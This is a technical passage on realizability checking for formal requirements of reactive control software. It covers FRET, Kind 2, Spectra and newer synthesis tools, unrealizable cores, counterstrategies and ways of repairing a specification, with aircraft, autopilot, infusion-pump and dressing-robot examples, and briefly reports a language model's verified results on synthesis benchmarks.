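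Realizability with unbounded integers or reals is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Programs therefore stop at a time limit and return "unknown". In the case studies by Gacek and colleagues, the program classified 11 of 20 specifications as realizable and seven as unrealizable, each in less than two seconds. It stopped without an answer on the other two after 1,000 seconds. A specification that returns "unknown" may still be unrealizable. For one of the two undecided cases, a microwave display, the researchers describe a real conflict between the requirements.

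### Why "unrealizable" is sometimes wrong

The program in those case studies, an extension of the model checker JKind, didn't compute the viable states. Its method resembles *k-induction*, a way of proving that a program never violates a property, and combines two checks for some number of ticks *n*:

- **Base check:** from some permitted initial state, the component can answer any allowed inputs for *n* ticks.
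- **Extension check:** every permitted path of *n* ticks, from any state, can continue for one more tick whatever the input.

The requirements are realizable if both checks hold, and unrealizable if the base check fails. The base check alternates between "for every input" and "there is a state" at each tick, which makes even small cases too hard for SMT solvers, the programs that decide such formulas about numbers. Gacek and colleagues therefore replaced it with the simpler condition that every permitted path of *n* ticks from an initial state can continue.

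This condition is too strict, because the component can choose which path to take. For example, if an aircraft must always be able to keep taxiing and one taxiway is a dead end, a controller can meet the requirement by never turning into that taxiway. But a permitted path leads into it, so the simplified check reports "unrealizable". The fixpoint method removes only the dead end and any taxiways that lead nowhere else, so it correctly reports "realizable".

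A verdict of "realizable" remains reliable, and the researchers verified the proofs with Coq, a proof-checking program. They also confirmed by hand that none of the seven "unrealizable" verdicts was a false alarm. A year later, *Towards Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts involving Infinite Theories* (2016) still acknowledged the possibility of false alarms as a tradeoff for a check that solvers can handle. A false alarm is less dangerous than a missed conflict, but an engineer who believes it may relax a safety requirement that needed no change.

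### Splitting the requirements

A large set of requirements often contains independent groups. If the taxiing aircraft also has to sound a horn when it detects an obstacle, the horn requirement can't conflict with the braking requirements because they constrain different outputs, even though both depend on *o*.

*From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, 2021) turns this observation into an exact method, which FRET uses. The tool builds a graph with a point for each requirement and a line between any two that mention the same output or internal variable. It then checks each *connected component*, a group of points joined by lines, separately. The paper's example is a controller for a tank that mixes liquids, with 12 requirements and six outputs. The requirements fall into six groups: three requirements for one valve, three for another, two for a third,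 two for the stirring motor, and one for each of the two timers.

The whole set is realizable exactly when every group is, provided that two conditions hold:

- **The groups share no outputs or internal variables.** Otherwise, one group may need a valve open while another needs it closed, even though each is realizable by itself.
- **Every group has the same assumptions, and these depend only on inputs.** Suppose one group assumes that an input is above 0 and another that it is below 3. If the input is 5, the first group would still have to satisfy its requirements when checked alone, whereas the complete specification demands nothing, because one of its assumptions is false. The split could then report a conflict that doesn't exist.

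Giving every group the full set of assumptions solves the problem in the second condition. But the theorem doesn't apply to an assumption that includes an output, such as "the tower never clears an aircraft that is braking".

According to Mavridou and colleagues, splitting makes the analysis faster and may give results for some groups when the complete set is too hard to analyze. It also narrows the search for a conflict. The benefit depends on the system. When FRET's developers formalized 11 requirements for an experimental aircraft that hovers on rotors and cruises on a wing, all 11 ended up in a single group, so splitting gave no benefit.

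### The autopilot case

The Lockheed Martin challenge set includes an autopilot with 13 requirements, most of them about when it changes state. Katis (2022) uses two of them to show a simple conflict in *Requirements elicitation, analysis and verification using FRET and CoCoSim*. From the state TRANSITION, the autopilot must change to STANDBY when the pilot is in control, and to NOMINAL when the system is supported and the sensor data are good. If all these conditions hold, the autopilot would have to enter both states at once.

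A less obvious conflict involves time. *Capture, Analyze, Diagnose*, by Katis, Mavridou and colleagues, quotes two requirements for an autopilot in the MANEUVER state. One requires it to change to STANDBY when the pilot is in control and the data are good, and to stay there for the next five ticks. The other requires it to change to TRANSITION within the next five ticks when the system is supported and the data are good. If the environment makes all these conditions true, no implementation can satisfy both requirements. A reviewer who reads them one at a time could easily miss the conflict, because each describes a reasonable change of state.

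FRET split the 13 requirements into three groups and found two of the groups unrealizable and one realizable. It can then search for the smallest subsets of requirements that conflict.

An earlier version of the check, which used a solver called AE-VAL to eliminate quantifiers, took 1,524.82 seconds, or about 25 minutes. FRET's developers switched to the quantifier elimination in Z3, a widely used SMT solver, and the time fell to 0.6 seconds. The older figure comes from an earlier publication, so the computers may have been different, but hardware can't explain a speedup of about 2,500 times. With a time limit of 20 minutes, an engineer would have received "unknown" from the old version and a definite answer from the new one. This is only one case, but it suggests that "unknown" is often due to the solver rather than the requirements, and that it is worth trying a second tool before simplifying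 the requirements.

### Realizable for the wrong reason

A component can meet its requirements by avoiding the situation that the engineer cares about. FRET's developers took the hovering aircraft's realizable requirements and deliberately changed one so that the aircraft had to fly faster than 30 knots while hovering, which contradicted another requirement. They also left out the requirement that the aircraft start in hover mode. To their surprise, the set was still realizable, because the mode was an output and an implementation could satisfy every requirement by never hovering. When they restored the missing requirement, the check reported the conflict.

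The component may also be able to make the assumptions false. Suppose an engineer assumes that the tower clears the aircraft at least once in every five ticks, and that it never clears an aircraft that was braking one tick earlier. If no requirement prevents the aircraft from braking constantly, it can do so, and the tower then cannot satisfy both assumptions. Once either assumption fails, the requirements no longer apply, and an aircraft that never moves counts as a correct implementation.

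By default, the model checker Kind 2 tests whether an environment could satisfy the assumptions. Its documentation page *Contract Check* warns that impossible assumptions can invalidate a proof about the whole system, just as impossible component requirements can. Spectra, a specification language with its own tools, has a similar test called well-separation.

### How the checkers compare

Katis and colleagues compare six tools that let engineers write requirements and check whether they are realizable:

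| Tool | Unbounded numbers | "Eventually" with no deadline | Splits the requirements | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRET | Yes | No | Yes | k-induction and fixpoint |
| SpeAR | Yes | No | No | k-induction |
| AGREE | Yes | No | No | k-induction |
| Spectra | No | Yes | No | Fixpoint |
| RATSY | No | Yes | No | Fixpoint |
| EARS-CTRL | No | No | No | Fixpoint |

Spectra and RATSY, the successor to the Requirements Analysis Tool, support GR(1), a part of LTL. EARS-CTRL accepts requirements written in the EARS templates and supports a smaller part of LTL. All three can only check systems with a finite number of states. SpeAR and AGREE use JKind's k-induction, so they may report a conflict where none exists.

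To check realizability, FRET translates the requirements into Lustre, a language for systems that run in discrete time steps, and sends them to its own version of JKind and to Kind 2. Engineers who know Lustre can use Kind 2 directly. For an unrealizable specification, Kind 2 returns a trace that ends with the component unable to meet all its guarantees, along with a set of guarantees that conflict at that point (Larraz and Tinelli, 2022, *Realizability Checking of Contracts with Kind 2*). Kind 2 can also check whether such a specification is at least consistent.

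FRET's developers made this comparison in about 2022. Their tool does seem the most suitable of the six for control software with numerical signals and deadlines. Spectra is a better choice if the requirements involve only a few modes and switches but the system must keep achieving its goals indefinitely.

### Newer tools and the competition results

Since then, researchers have made progress on requirements that combine unbounded numbers with "eventually". Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman (2026), in *sweap*, give an example with two counters, *x* and *y*. The controller must bring *y* to zero, but it can lower *y* by one only when *x* is zero, and the environment then resets *x* to any number. The controller can always win by counting *x* down and lowering *y* once in each cycle. But no fixed number of ticks is enough, so a program that extends its analysis one tick at a time will never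 finish.

*Issy* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2025) handles such cases with *acceleration*. The tool looks for a quantity that the controller can keep reducing, such as the distance to the goal. If it finds one, it establishes in a single step that the controller will reach the goal. With 20 minutes and one processor core per problem, the best single configuration solved 89 of 95 problems written as games and 73 of 102 written in temporal logic. Issy can also write a program that meets the requirements, and did so for 106 of the 130 specifications that one of its methods had found realizable.

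The tool sweap replaces the numbers with a finite set of intervals. If the thresholds 0, 4 and 10 matter for *x*, it uses two bits to track which of four intervals *x* lies in. It then solves the resulting finite game. The environment chooses among the intervals that *x* might have reached, so a controller that wins this game also wins the original one. If the environment wins only because of the simplification, sweap adds more detail.

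Letting the environment choose the interval worked badly for some unrealizable requirements, because the environment would have needed infinitely many intervals to keep track of *x*. The 2026 version can let the controller choose the interval. This makes the controller's task easier, so if the environment still wins, the requirements are unrealizable.

It isn't clear whether Issy or sweap is better, since each team ran its own comparison. Heim and Dimitrova report that Issy mostly outperforms its rivals, but they used a 2024 version of sweap and compared its time for building a whole implementation with Issy's time for the yes-or-no check. Azzopardi and colleagues report that their new version of sweap outperforms its only competitor. Neither tool reads FRETish, and sweap supports integers but not reals, so an engineer would have to translate FRET requirements first.

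Finite-state tools compete regularly in SYNTCOMP, the reactive synthesis competition, where they must decide whether an implementation exists and, if so, build one. According to *Natural Synthesis* (2026), the 2025 winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 of 1,586 temporal logic problems, and SemML solved 1,295. Each tool had an hour and 160 GB of memory per problem. Both therefore solved about 82% of the problems despite the doubly exponential worst case, but the problems were not chosen to represent aircraft requirements.

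The paper also reports a higher score for a general language model, GPT-5.5. The model had to write either a circuit that meets the specification or a circuit that plays the environment and always wins. A model checker then tested the circuit and returned a counterexample if the circuit failed. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 problems at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of corrections. The 1,392 included 752 unrealizable specifications, so the method also works when no implementation exists. With its reasoning switched off, the model solved only 123 problems.

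The verdicts don't depend on trusting the language model, because the model checker proves each accepted circuit correct. The comparison with the dedicated tools is less certain, because the problems are public and the language model may have seen some of them in training, although the researchers removed names and comments. The two kinds of system also used very different computing resources. The method gave no verdict on the remaining 119 problems, since failing to find a circuit doesn't prove that none exists.

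## Finding and repairing the cause when no implementation exists

A verdict of "unrealizable" applies to the whole set of requirements, so the engineer must still find which ones conflict. This is obvious with only R1 and R2, but a real component may have dozens of requirements, and some conflicts arise only when three or four are combined. The tools therefore look for an *unrealizable core*, a subset that is unrealizable but becomes realizable if any one requirement is removed.

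The search works because adding a requirement never makes an unrealizable set realizable; it only gives the component more to satisfy. This holds as long as the assumptions stay the same, but adding an assumption can make the set realizable.

### Narrowing a conflict down to a core

The simplest method removes requirements one at a time and leaves each one out if the rest are still unrealizable. FRET, RATSY and Spectra instead use *delta debugging*, which tries to discard many requirements at once. Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, give the algorithm, which in outline is:

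1. Split the set into two parts.
2. Check each part by itself. If one is unrealizable, discard everything else and start again with that part.
3. Otherwise, leave out each part in turn and check the rest. If the rest is unrealizable, discard the part left out and go back to step 2 with the parts that remain.
4. If nothing could be discarded, split the set into twice as many parts and go back to step 2. Once every part is a single requirement and nothing can be discarded, the set is a core.

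Suppose the taxiing aircraft has eight requirements about its brake. Requirement 3 is R1′, the strengthened version of R1, which requires braking to continue for two more ticks after each tick with an obstacle. Requirement 6 is R2. The only conflict is between these two requirements.

| Check | Requirements checked | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | Realizable | |
| 2 | 5–8 | Realizable | Split into four pairs |
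| 3 | 3–8 | Unrealizable | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | Realizable | |
| 5 | 3–6 | Unrealizable | Discard 7 and 8 |
| 6 | 4, 5, 6 | Realizable | Keep 3 |
| 7 | 3, 5, 6 | Unrealizable | Discard 4 |
| 8 | 3, 6 | Unrealizable | Discard 5; the core is 3 and 6 |

The table leaves out checks whose result is already known. For example, requirements 3 and 4 must be realizable together because 1–4 are.

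Removing one requirement at a time would also have taken eight checks here. Delta debugging needs fewer checks when a large set has a small core whose members are close together. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of requirements in the best case, and with the square of the number of requirements in the worst case. If a check times out and returns "unknown", the tool can't safely discard anything based on that check, so the result may include requirements unrelated to the conflict.

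### Collecting all the cores

Repairing one core may leave other conflicts in place. To find every core, Maoz and Shalom's algorithm Punch removes each member of the first core in turn from the *complete* set. If the remaining set is realizable, that member belongs to every core. If it is still unrealizable, it contains another core, and Punch searches it in the same way.

The example is a lift with three floors. It must start on the first floor, never move up unless someone has pressed a button, and keep revisiting every floor. It must also answer every request eventually and move at most one floor at a time. The first core consists of the requirements to start on the first floor, not move up without a request, and keep revisiting the second floor. These conflict because the lift can't leave the first floor if nobody ever presses a button.

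Dropping the requirement that sets the starting floor doesn't help, because the lift must keep returning to the first floor anyway and will then be stuck there. Dropping the rule about moving up makes the rest realizable, so this rule belongs to all six cores. An engineer who wants to repair the lift by changing a single requirement has to change this one.

Unrealizable specifications seem to normally have several cores. Maoz and Shalom examined 40 unrealizable specifications for Lego robots, and 28 had more than one core. Nine had at least ten, and four had at least 100. The cores were small, containing about five of 25 guarantees. Undergraduates with no experience of temporal logic wrote the specifications, so professional ones may be tidier. Nobody tested whether seeing the cores helped people find their mistakes.

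FRET also computes every core and draws the requirements and cores around a circle, with a line from each requirement to the cores it belongs to. It found four cores for one of the autopilot's two unrealizable groups. With 100 cores the diagram would probably be unreadable, and it would be better to start with the requirements that all the cores share.

### Reading a counterexample

A core identifies the conflicting requirements, and a counterexample shows how the environment exploits them. Here are the environment's winning moves against R1′ and R2 from the fixpoint example, which assumed that an obstacle and a clearance never coincide:

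| | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *o* (obstacle) | 1 | 0 |
| *c* (cleared) | 0 | 1 |
| *b* (brake) | 1 | ? |

The counterexample is easiest to read from the end, where no value of *b* satisfies both requirements. The engineer then has to ask whether these inputs could really occur. If the tower can clear an aircraft just after an obstacle has moved away, the requirements need to change; otherwise, the specification is missing an assumption.

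FRET's developers found that one trace was rarely enough to understand a conflict, so they let users open the trace in the simulator and edit it. Moving the clearance to tick 2 produces the same conflict, and moving it to tick 3 removes it.

When the component has a choice, a single trace can't show why every choice fails. The engineer then needs a *counterstrategy*, which gives the environment's next move for each thing the component might do. The user guide for Spectra, published by Tel Aviv University, has an elevator that must move exactly one floor up or down at every tick and must eventually reach a requested floor. The environment wins as follows:

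| Elevator is at | Environment requests | Elevator can go to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 or 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

In every row, the elevator can't reach the requested floor in a single move, and the environment changes the request before the elevator gets there. This suggests that the specification is missing the assumption that a request stays the same until the elevator has answered it. Adding this assumption makes the specification realizable.

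Counterstrategies can become very large because they need an entry for every possible choice. Spectra can summarise one as a small graph that shows where the environment drives the component out of a group of states and where it traps the component in a cycle. According to *Spectra* (2019), the engineer can also play against the counterstrategy.

### The infusion pump

People can easily misread a conflict that a tool has found, as happened with the requirements for an infusion pump that gives pain medication. Gacek and colleagues had shown that the 12 requirements on one of the pump's components were unrealizable, and they attributed this to a conflict between two of them, G1 and G7, which can require different flow rates.

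FRET's developers later rewrote the 12 requirements as 26 in FRETish. The set grew because they replaced the integer for the current mode with eight separate modes. G1, for example, became three requirements: the pump is in at least one of the eight modes, the flow is zero in mode 0, and the flow is zero in mode 1. Other new requirements had to state that the pump is never in two modes at once. The developers used Kind 2 to show that the new set was equivalent to the old one.

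FRET found eight minimal cores. G1 and G7 do not form one by themselves, because an implementation can satisfy both by never entering mode 0 or mode 1. At least one core contains a third requirement, G11, which forces the pump into mode 1 for certain inputs. The zero flow required by G1 conflicts with the flow required by G7 only in that case.

Gacek and colleagues correctly found the requirements unrealizable and identified two of the three requirements in this core. But an engineer working from their explanation would have had no reason to reconsider G11, which might be the wrong one, and would not have known about the other cores.

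### Weakening a requirement or its deadline

To repair a set without adding assumptions, the engineer has to weaken at least one requirement from every core. The tool can't determine which one, because it treats a requirement that prevents collisions the same as one that keeps traffic moving. In the running example, removing the two extra ticks of braking from R1′ would make the set realizable under the existing assumption. But the engineer added those ticks to protect against flickering reports, and removing them would remove that protection.

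Relaxing R2's deadline would not make these requirements realizable. Suppose R2 only required the aircraft to release its brake within *n* ticks of a clearance, G(*c* → F≤*n* ¬*b*). For any *n*, the environment can present an obstacle at tick 0, a clearance at tick 1 and an obstacle at every later tick, so R1′ never allows the aircraft to release the brake. A longer deadline helps only if the obligation that delays the response is sure to end.

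If a model of the system already exists, a program can work out how far to extend a requirement's time limit. *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) starts with a requirement that the model violates. A model checker produces a violating trace, and the program extends the time limit just enough for the requirement to hold on that trace. These steps repeat until the requirement holds on the model or no extension can help. The result is the tightest limit that the model can meet.

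The researchers tried the program on a model of a robot that leaves its base to look for food and was supposed to return within 3 time units. The first trace showed the robot looping forever between two search states, so no time limit would have been enough. The researchers had left the battery out of the model. Once they added a battery that sends the robot home when it runs low, the program took four rounds to reach a limit of 20 time units.

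This fits one requirement to one existing design, so it is a different problem from realizability, as Andrew and colleagues say. The program changes only the upper end of a single time interval, which the user has to choose. In eight FRET case studies, 124 of 419 requirements had an interval it could weaken (the paper's text gives 127). Most of the others have timings such as "always" or "eventually", with no limit to adjust.

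The main danger is that engineers will treat what the system can do as what it ought to do. One of the paper's examples is a lung ventilator that must stay on for 120 minutes after a power failure. If a degraded ventilator lasts only 90 minutes, that is useful to know, but it still fails because regulations require 120.

### Adding an assumption

Programs can also suggest assumptions. The method in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (2016) takes one run of a counterstrategy together with the core, derives a formula that explains why the run violates the guarantees, and proposes its negation as an assumption. For the trace above, a suitable assumption would be that the tower never clears the aircraft one tick after an obstacle, G(*o* → X ¬*c*). The environment can then wait one more tick before clearing it, so the next round would add G(*o* → X X ¬*c*). With these two assumptions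 and the original one, R1′ and R2 are realizable.

*Efficient Reactive Synthesis* (2024) derives assumptions from the core, and smaller cores lead to more precise assumptions. *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications*, by Maoz, Ringert and Shalom, offers two repair algorithms. One can suggest many different repairs but sometimes finds none, while the other always finds a repair if one exists but suggests only one.

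All of these methods look for an assumption that is sufficient for an implementation to exist. Whether the assumption is true depends on how the tower behaves. "The tower never clears any aircraft" would also be sufficient. The three assumptions above are more reasonable, but they require the person in the tower to know exactly when the aircraft last had an obstacle in front of it. If that person gives a clearance too early, the requirements no longer apply, and an implementation that releases the brake in front of an obstacle would be formally correct.

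### Assumptions that the component can break

An assumption that mentions outputs can also let the component satisfy the specification by making the assumption false. In the simplest case, given in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), the assumption is that an output eventually becomes true. The component can keep that output false forever and then no longer has to meet its guarantees. The paper therefore requires that some environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the component does.

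A stricter condition, *well-separation*, requires that the component can't force the environment to break its assumptions from any state the two can reach. The Spectra guide illustrates the difference with a robot that carries cargo between stations. One assumption is that the robot finds a station again and again, and another is that its station sensor doesn't change while the motor is stopped. An environment in which the sensor always reports a station would satisfy both, so they pass the test from 2008. But in any realistic environment the robot will at some point be between stations, and if it stops there for good, the environment can no longer satisfy both.

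The check itself is a small change to the realizability game. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, describe it for GR(1):

1. Keep the assumptions and remove all the guarantees.
2. Give the component a goal that nothing can achieve, namely that "false" holds infinitely often.
3. Compute whether the component can still win from some state that the environment can reach.

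Since the goal is impossible, the component can win only by making an assumption false. If it can, the tool reduces the assumptions to a core in the same way as it does for guarantees. The guide's example has five assumptions, and the core is the two about the station.

*On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) reports running this check on 79 specifications and finding that the problem was common. Another option is to leave the assumptions unchanged and build an implementation that never prevents the environment from meeting them. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) shows how to construct one.

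On the taxiway, R1′ and R2 become realizable together if the engineer assumes that the tower never clears an aircraft that was braking one tick earlier, G(*b* → X ¬*c*). If the engineer also assumes a clearance at least once in every five ticks, the well-separation check fails because, as in the earlier case, the aircraft can brake constantly and force the tower to violate one of the assumptions.

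Without the five-tick assumption, the check passes because the tower can choose never to give a clearance. But an aircraft that starts braking and never stops still meets every requirement. Well-separation detects assumptions that the component can break, but not a specification that the component can meet without doing its job or breaking any assumptions.

### Giving the obstacle priority over the clearance

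The remaining repair is to decide which requirement gives way when both apply. For the taxiing aircraft it should clearly be the clearance. The new version of R2 releases the brake only if there is no obstacle at the current tick and there was none at the two ticks before it:

**R2′:** G((*c* ∧ ¬*o* ∧ ¬Y *o* ∧ ¬Y Y *o*) → ¬*b*)

R1′ requires braking exactly when there is an obstacle at one of those three ticks, so R1′ and R2′ never apply at the same time. The state table confirms this. As before, *k* is the number of ticks for which the controller must still brake, but an obstacle may now coincide with a clearance because no assumption prevents it.

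| *k* | No obstacle, no clearance | Obstacle, with or without clearance | Clearance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Free to choose; *k* stays 0 | Brake; *k* becomes 2 | Release; *k* stays 0 |
| 1 | Brake; *k* becomes 0 | Brake; *k* becomes 2 | Brake; *k* becomes 0 |
| 2 | Brake; *k* becomes 1 | Brake; *k* stays 2 | Brake; *k* becomes 1 |

The controller is never stuck, so the fixpoint method removes no states in its first round and stops. R1′ and R2′ are therefore realizable without any assumption. One implementation brakes whenever there is an obstacle or *k* is above 0, and releases the brake otherwise.

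R2′ uses the same three-tick condition as the assumptions about the tower, but makes the aircraft responsible for it. If the tower clears the aircraft too early, the aircraft keeps braking.

The repair can leave the aircraft waiting for the tower to clear it again. If a clearance lasts only one tick and comes just after an obstacle, nothing requires the aircraft to release its brake later. Whether this matters depends on how long a clearance lasts in practice. The controller could remember a clearance, but the aircraft might then act on an outdated one.

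A repair can also give priority to the wrong requirement. In the autopilot conflict between STANDBY and NOMINAL, adding "and the pilot is not in control" to the second requirement resolves the conflict in the pilot's favour. Adding the opposite condition to the first requirement instead would also pass the tool's check.

### When a mode that never occurs hides a conflict

After a repair, the engineer runs the check again, but its verdict needs checking too. For the experimental hovering aircraft, a "lift-plus-cruise" design, the first version of the requirements produced counterexamples that made no sense, with a violation at the first tick. Two requirements referred to a variable's previous value, which doesn't exist at that tick. FRET's developers added operators that specify an initial value, and the tool then found all 11 requirements realizable in about 8 seconds.

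Their deliberately contradictory version also passed, as long as the aircraft never had to hover. Once they restored the requirement that it start in hover mode, the tool reported a core of three requirements, consisting of that one and the two that contradict each other. The infusion pump had the same structure, with G11 forcing the pump into the mode where the conflict occurred.

The original verdict is also weaker than it looks. The developers describe the variables in their printed requirements, including airspeed, as outputs, but a real aircraft can't set its airspeed at will because wind and inertia affect it. If a requirement set has no inputs, the environment controls nothing, and the check only establishes that some trace satisfies all the requirements.

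Engineers can look for hidden conflicts of this kind in any mode by inserting a contradiction on purpose, as the developers did. If the verdict doesn't change, an implementation can avoid the mode. A more direct test is to add a temporary requirement that the system start in the mode, or enter it within a few ticks, and check again. If the set becomes unrealizable, the core shows whether the requirements for that mode conflict or whether the environment can simply keep the system out of it. This is worth doing for every condition that depends on an output, but not for conditions that depend only on inputs, because the component can't avoid those.

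A vacuity check can detect parts of a specification that have no effect. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) found that such parts are common in published benchmarks, and its tool also narrows the cause to a core.

When a tool builds an implementation as well as checking whether one exists, engineers can examine it. Conner and colleagues do this for robots whose supervisor starts actions, such as planning a path, and reacts when they succeed or fail. Their *auditor* checks every state of the generated strategy, looking for deadlocks, violations of the protocol between supervisor and robot, and states from which the robot can no longer reach its goal.

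They compared two ways of specifying what happens when an action fails and the robot tries again, each with and without a memory of unfinished actions. Some of the specifications were realizable but led to strategies that entered a cycle from which the goal was unreachable. Only one of the four combinations produced usable supervisors in all six comparisons, whichever way they encoded the robot's actions. The pipeline does not generate a supervisor if the auditor finds a defect, but a failed well-separation check produces only a warning. The audit covers one strategy, so a handwritten supervisor based on the same requirements could still contain such a cycle.

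## Checking requirements that depend on a learned component

The repaired requirements R1′ and R2′ are realizable, but only for a controller that always receives correct information about whether an obstacle is ahead. Both use *o*, the actual presence of an obstacle, as an input, and the check assumes that the controller reads every input correctly. The taxiing controller reads only the network's report *d*, which can differ from *o*.

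### When the controller can't observe the obstacle

A more realistic check would treat *o* as a *hidden* input. The environment still sets *o*, and it still appears in the requirements, but the controller's choices can depend only on *c* (the clearance) and *d*. The controller must then satisfy the requirements for every sequence of obstacles the assumptions allow.

R1′ requires braking if there was an obstacle in the last three ticks, counting the current one. R2′ requires the aircraft to release its brake on a clearance if there was no obstacle in those ticks. Suppose the controller has no information about obstacles. An obstacle might be present at any tick, so the controller can be sure of satisfying R1′ only by braking all the time. The way might also have been clear for three ticks, so it can be sure of satisfying R2′ only by releasing the brake on every clearance. It can't do both,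 so the set is unrealizable. Hiding *o* in effect turns R2′ back into R2, which caused the original conflict.

The table repeats this reasoning for different assumptions about the detector:

| What the controller knows | When it must brake to be sure of R1′ | When it must release on a clearance to be sure of R2′ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *o* itself | Obstacle in the last three ticks | No obstacle in the last three ticks | Realizable |
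| Nothing about *o* | Always | Always | Unrealizable |
| *d*, which always equals *o* | Report in the last three ticks | No report in the last three ticks | Realizable |
| *d*, which never misses an obstacle but may give false alarms | Report in the last three ticks | Always | Unrealizable |
| *d*, which never gives false alarms but may miss obstacles | Always | No report in the last three ticks | Unrealizable |

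A detector that never misses an obstacle, G(*o* → *d*), is therefore not enough by itself. If a clearance arrives during a report, the report may be a false alarm, and R2′ would then require the aircraft to move. The engineer can fix this by writing the release rule in terms of what the controller observes:

**R2″:** G((*c* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬Y *d* ∧ ¬Y Y *d*) → ¬*b*)

R1′ and R2″ are realizable if G(*o* → *d*) holds, because the controller can brake if the network reported an obstacle in the last three ticks and release the brake otherwise. But a network that reports an obstacle in every image also satisfies the assumption, and the aircraft then never moves. The network therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms.

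An engineer could also rewrite R1′ in terms of *d*. The requirements would then no longer mention obstacles, so the set would be realizable without any assumption about the detector. That verdict would be correct for the controller, but the aircraft's safety would still depend on G(*o* → *d*), which the check doesn't cover. This is easy to overlook when the variable has a name like "obstacle", which could mean either the object or the detector's report.

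Kupferman and Vardi studied this problem, known as *synthesis with incomplete information*, in 1997. They proved that hiding inputs doesn't increase the worst-case complexity, which for LTL remains doubly exponential. But a program that solves the problem must track the set of states that the controller can't rule out, and 20 states can form about a million such sets. For a few requirements, an engineer can instead rewrite the formulas by hand to cover the worst case, as in the table, and give them to an ordinary checker.

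### How long an assumption about the detector lasts

The assumption G(*o* → *d*) requires *o* → *d* to hold at every tick. If the network misses an obstacle in 2% of the images that show one, and the misses are independent, the probability that it reports the obstacle in all of 100 such images is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. At ten images a second, the assumption therefore fails with a probability of about 0.87 during ten seconds of taxiing behind another vehicle.

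A weaker assumption is that no obstacle goes unreported for three ticks in a row. The engineer then has to relax R1′ so that the aircraft must brake only once an obstacle has been present for three ticks. At 10 metres per second, the extra two ticks add 2 metres to the stopping distance.

Whether this helps depends on how strongly the misses cluster in successive images. The last column of this table assumes the same overall miss rate of 2%, but a 90% chance that a further miss follows each miss:

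| Event in 100 images with an obstacle | Independent misses | Clustered misses |
|---|---|---|
| At least one miss | 87% | 20% |
| At least three misses in a row | 0.08% | 16% |

The weaker assumption is about a thousand times less likely to fail than the strict one if misses are independent, but hardly less likely if they cluster. A test on shuffled images gives a 2% miss rate in both cases, so engineers need evidence from continuous sequences of images.

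A single unreported obstacle breaks the assumption, and an implementation that never braked again would then still be formally correct. The simple controller that brakes after any report in the last three ticks behaves much better, since a miss can affect only three ticks. To require this behaviour, the engineer can put the assumption inside the requirement. With *m* for a miss (*o* ∧ ¬*d*), R1′ becomes

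G(((*o* ∨ Y *o* ∨ Y Y *o*) ∧ ¬*m* ∧ ¬Y *m* ∧ ¬Y Y *m*) → *b*).

The simple controller satisfies this formula in every run, no matter how the network behaves. A miss now suspends the guarantee for three ticks rather than for the rest of the run. The aircraft may still hit an obstacle during those three ticks, or during a longer series of misses.

### The dressing robot

*Plenty to FRET About* applies FRET to a robot that has to perceive a person's movements, speech and clothing while helping them dress. Hazard analyses had produced 146 requirements in ordinary English. Two researchers formalised them over ten weeks and spent about ten hours clarifying ambiguous requirements with an expert on the robot. That expert and an expert on FRET then reviewed every formalised requirement.

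The 146 requirements became 117 different ones in FRETish. The researchers split some, such as one that recommended tracking the user's position, warning the user at a boundary and/or providing an emergency stop, which became three. More often, different hazards had led to the same requirement. For example, two hazards at different stages of dressing both required the robot to pause and remind the user to keep still when it detects a potential collision. The researchers kept the links to both hazards so that nobody would delete the requirement after resolving only one.

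They also had to replace vague words with numbers based on the expert's laboratory experience. "Timely" became 5 ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and a "high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9.

The formalised requirements show how easily a specification can omit perception. One English requirement is that the robot shall detect when it has lost track of the user and immediately stop moving. In FRETish it reads "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". The English sentence requires detection and stopping, but the formula requires only stopping, because it treats loss of tracking as a signal that the robot is assumed to read. Another requirement is about detection: "whenever potential_robot_user_collision", the robot must satisfy "collision_detected". If the potential collision is an input, an implementation can satisfy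 this by copying the input to the output. A verdict of "realizable" then does not show whether cameras and software could detect the collision.

The researchers checked realizability separately for each of six categories of requirement, which FRET again split into independent groups:

| Category | Requirements | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and risk mitigation | 42 | Four groups unrealizable at the first tick; two time-outs; one crash of Kind 2 |
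| Communication and decision support | 35 | Errors at the first tick; two conflicts between requirements |
| Team capabilities and authority | 20 | Several time-outs; three errors at the first tick |
| Control and coordination | 10 | Several errors at the first tick |
| Information sharing and awareness | 9 | None |
| Team performance monitoring | 1 | None |

The researchers attribute the errors at the first tick to missing information about how the robot starts. Without it, the environment can choose starting conditions that would never occur in practice, so these verdicts probably reveal gaps in the specification rather than real contradictions. Correcting these gaps is future work.

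Checking each category separately can also miss conflicts between categories, because they share some outputs. For example, two categories contain the same formula about stopping the audio when the user speaks. A safety requirement could therefore contradict a communication requirement without any of the six checks detecting it.

Both conflicts involve a requirement that the robot immediately confirm a command whenever there is ambiguity or risk. Under two other requirements, whenever speech is incomplete or background noise is too loud, the robot must use more than one kind of input before it confirms. If a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot has to confirm it immediately and also wait.

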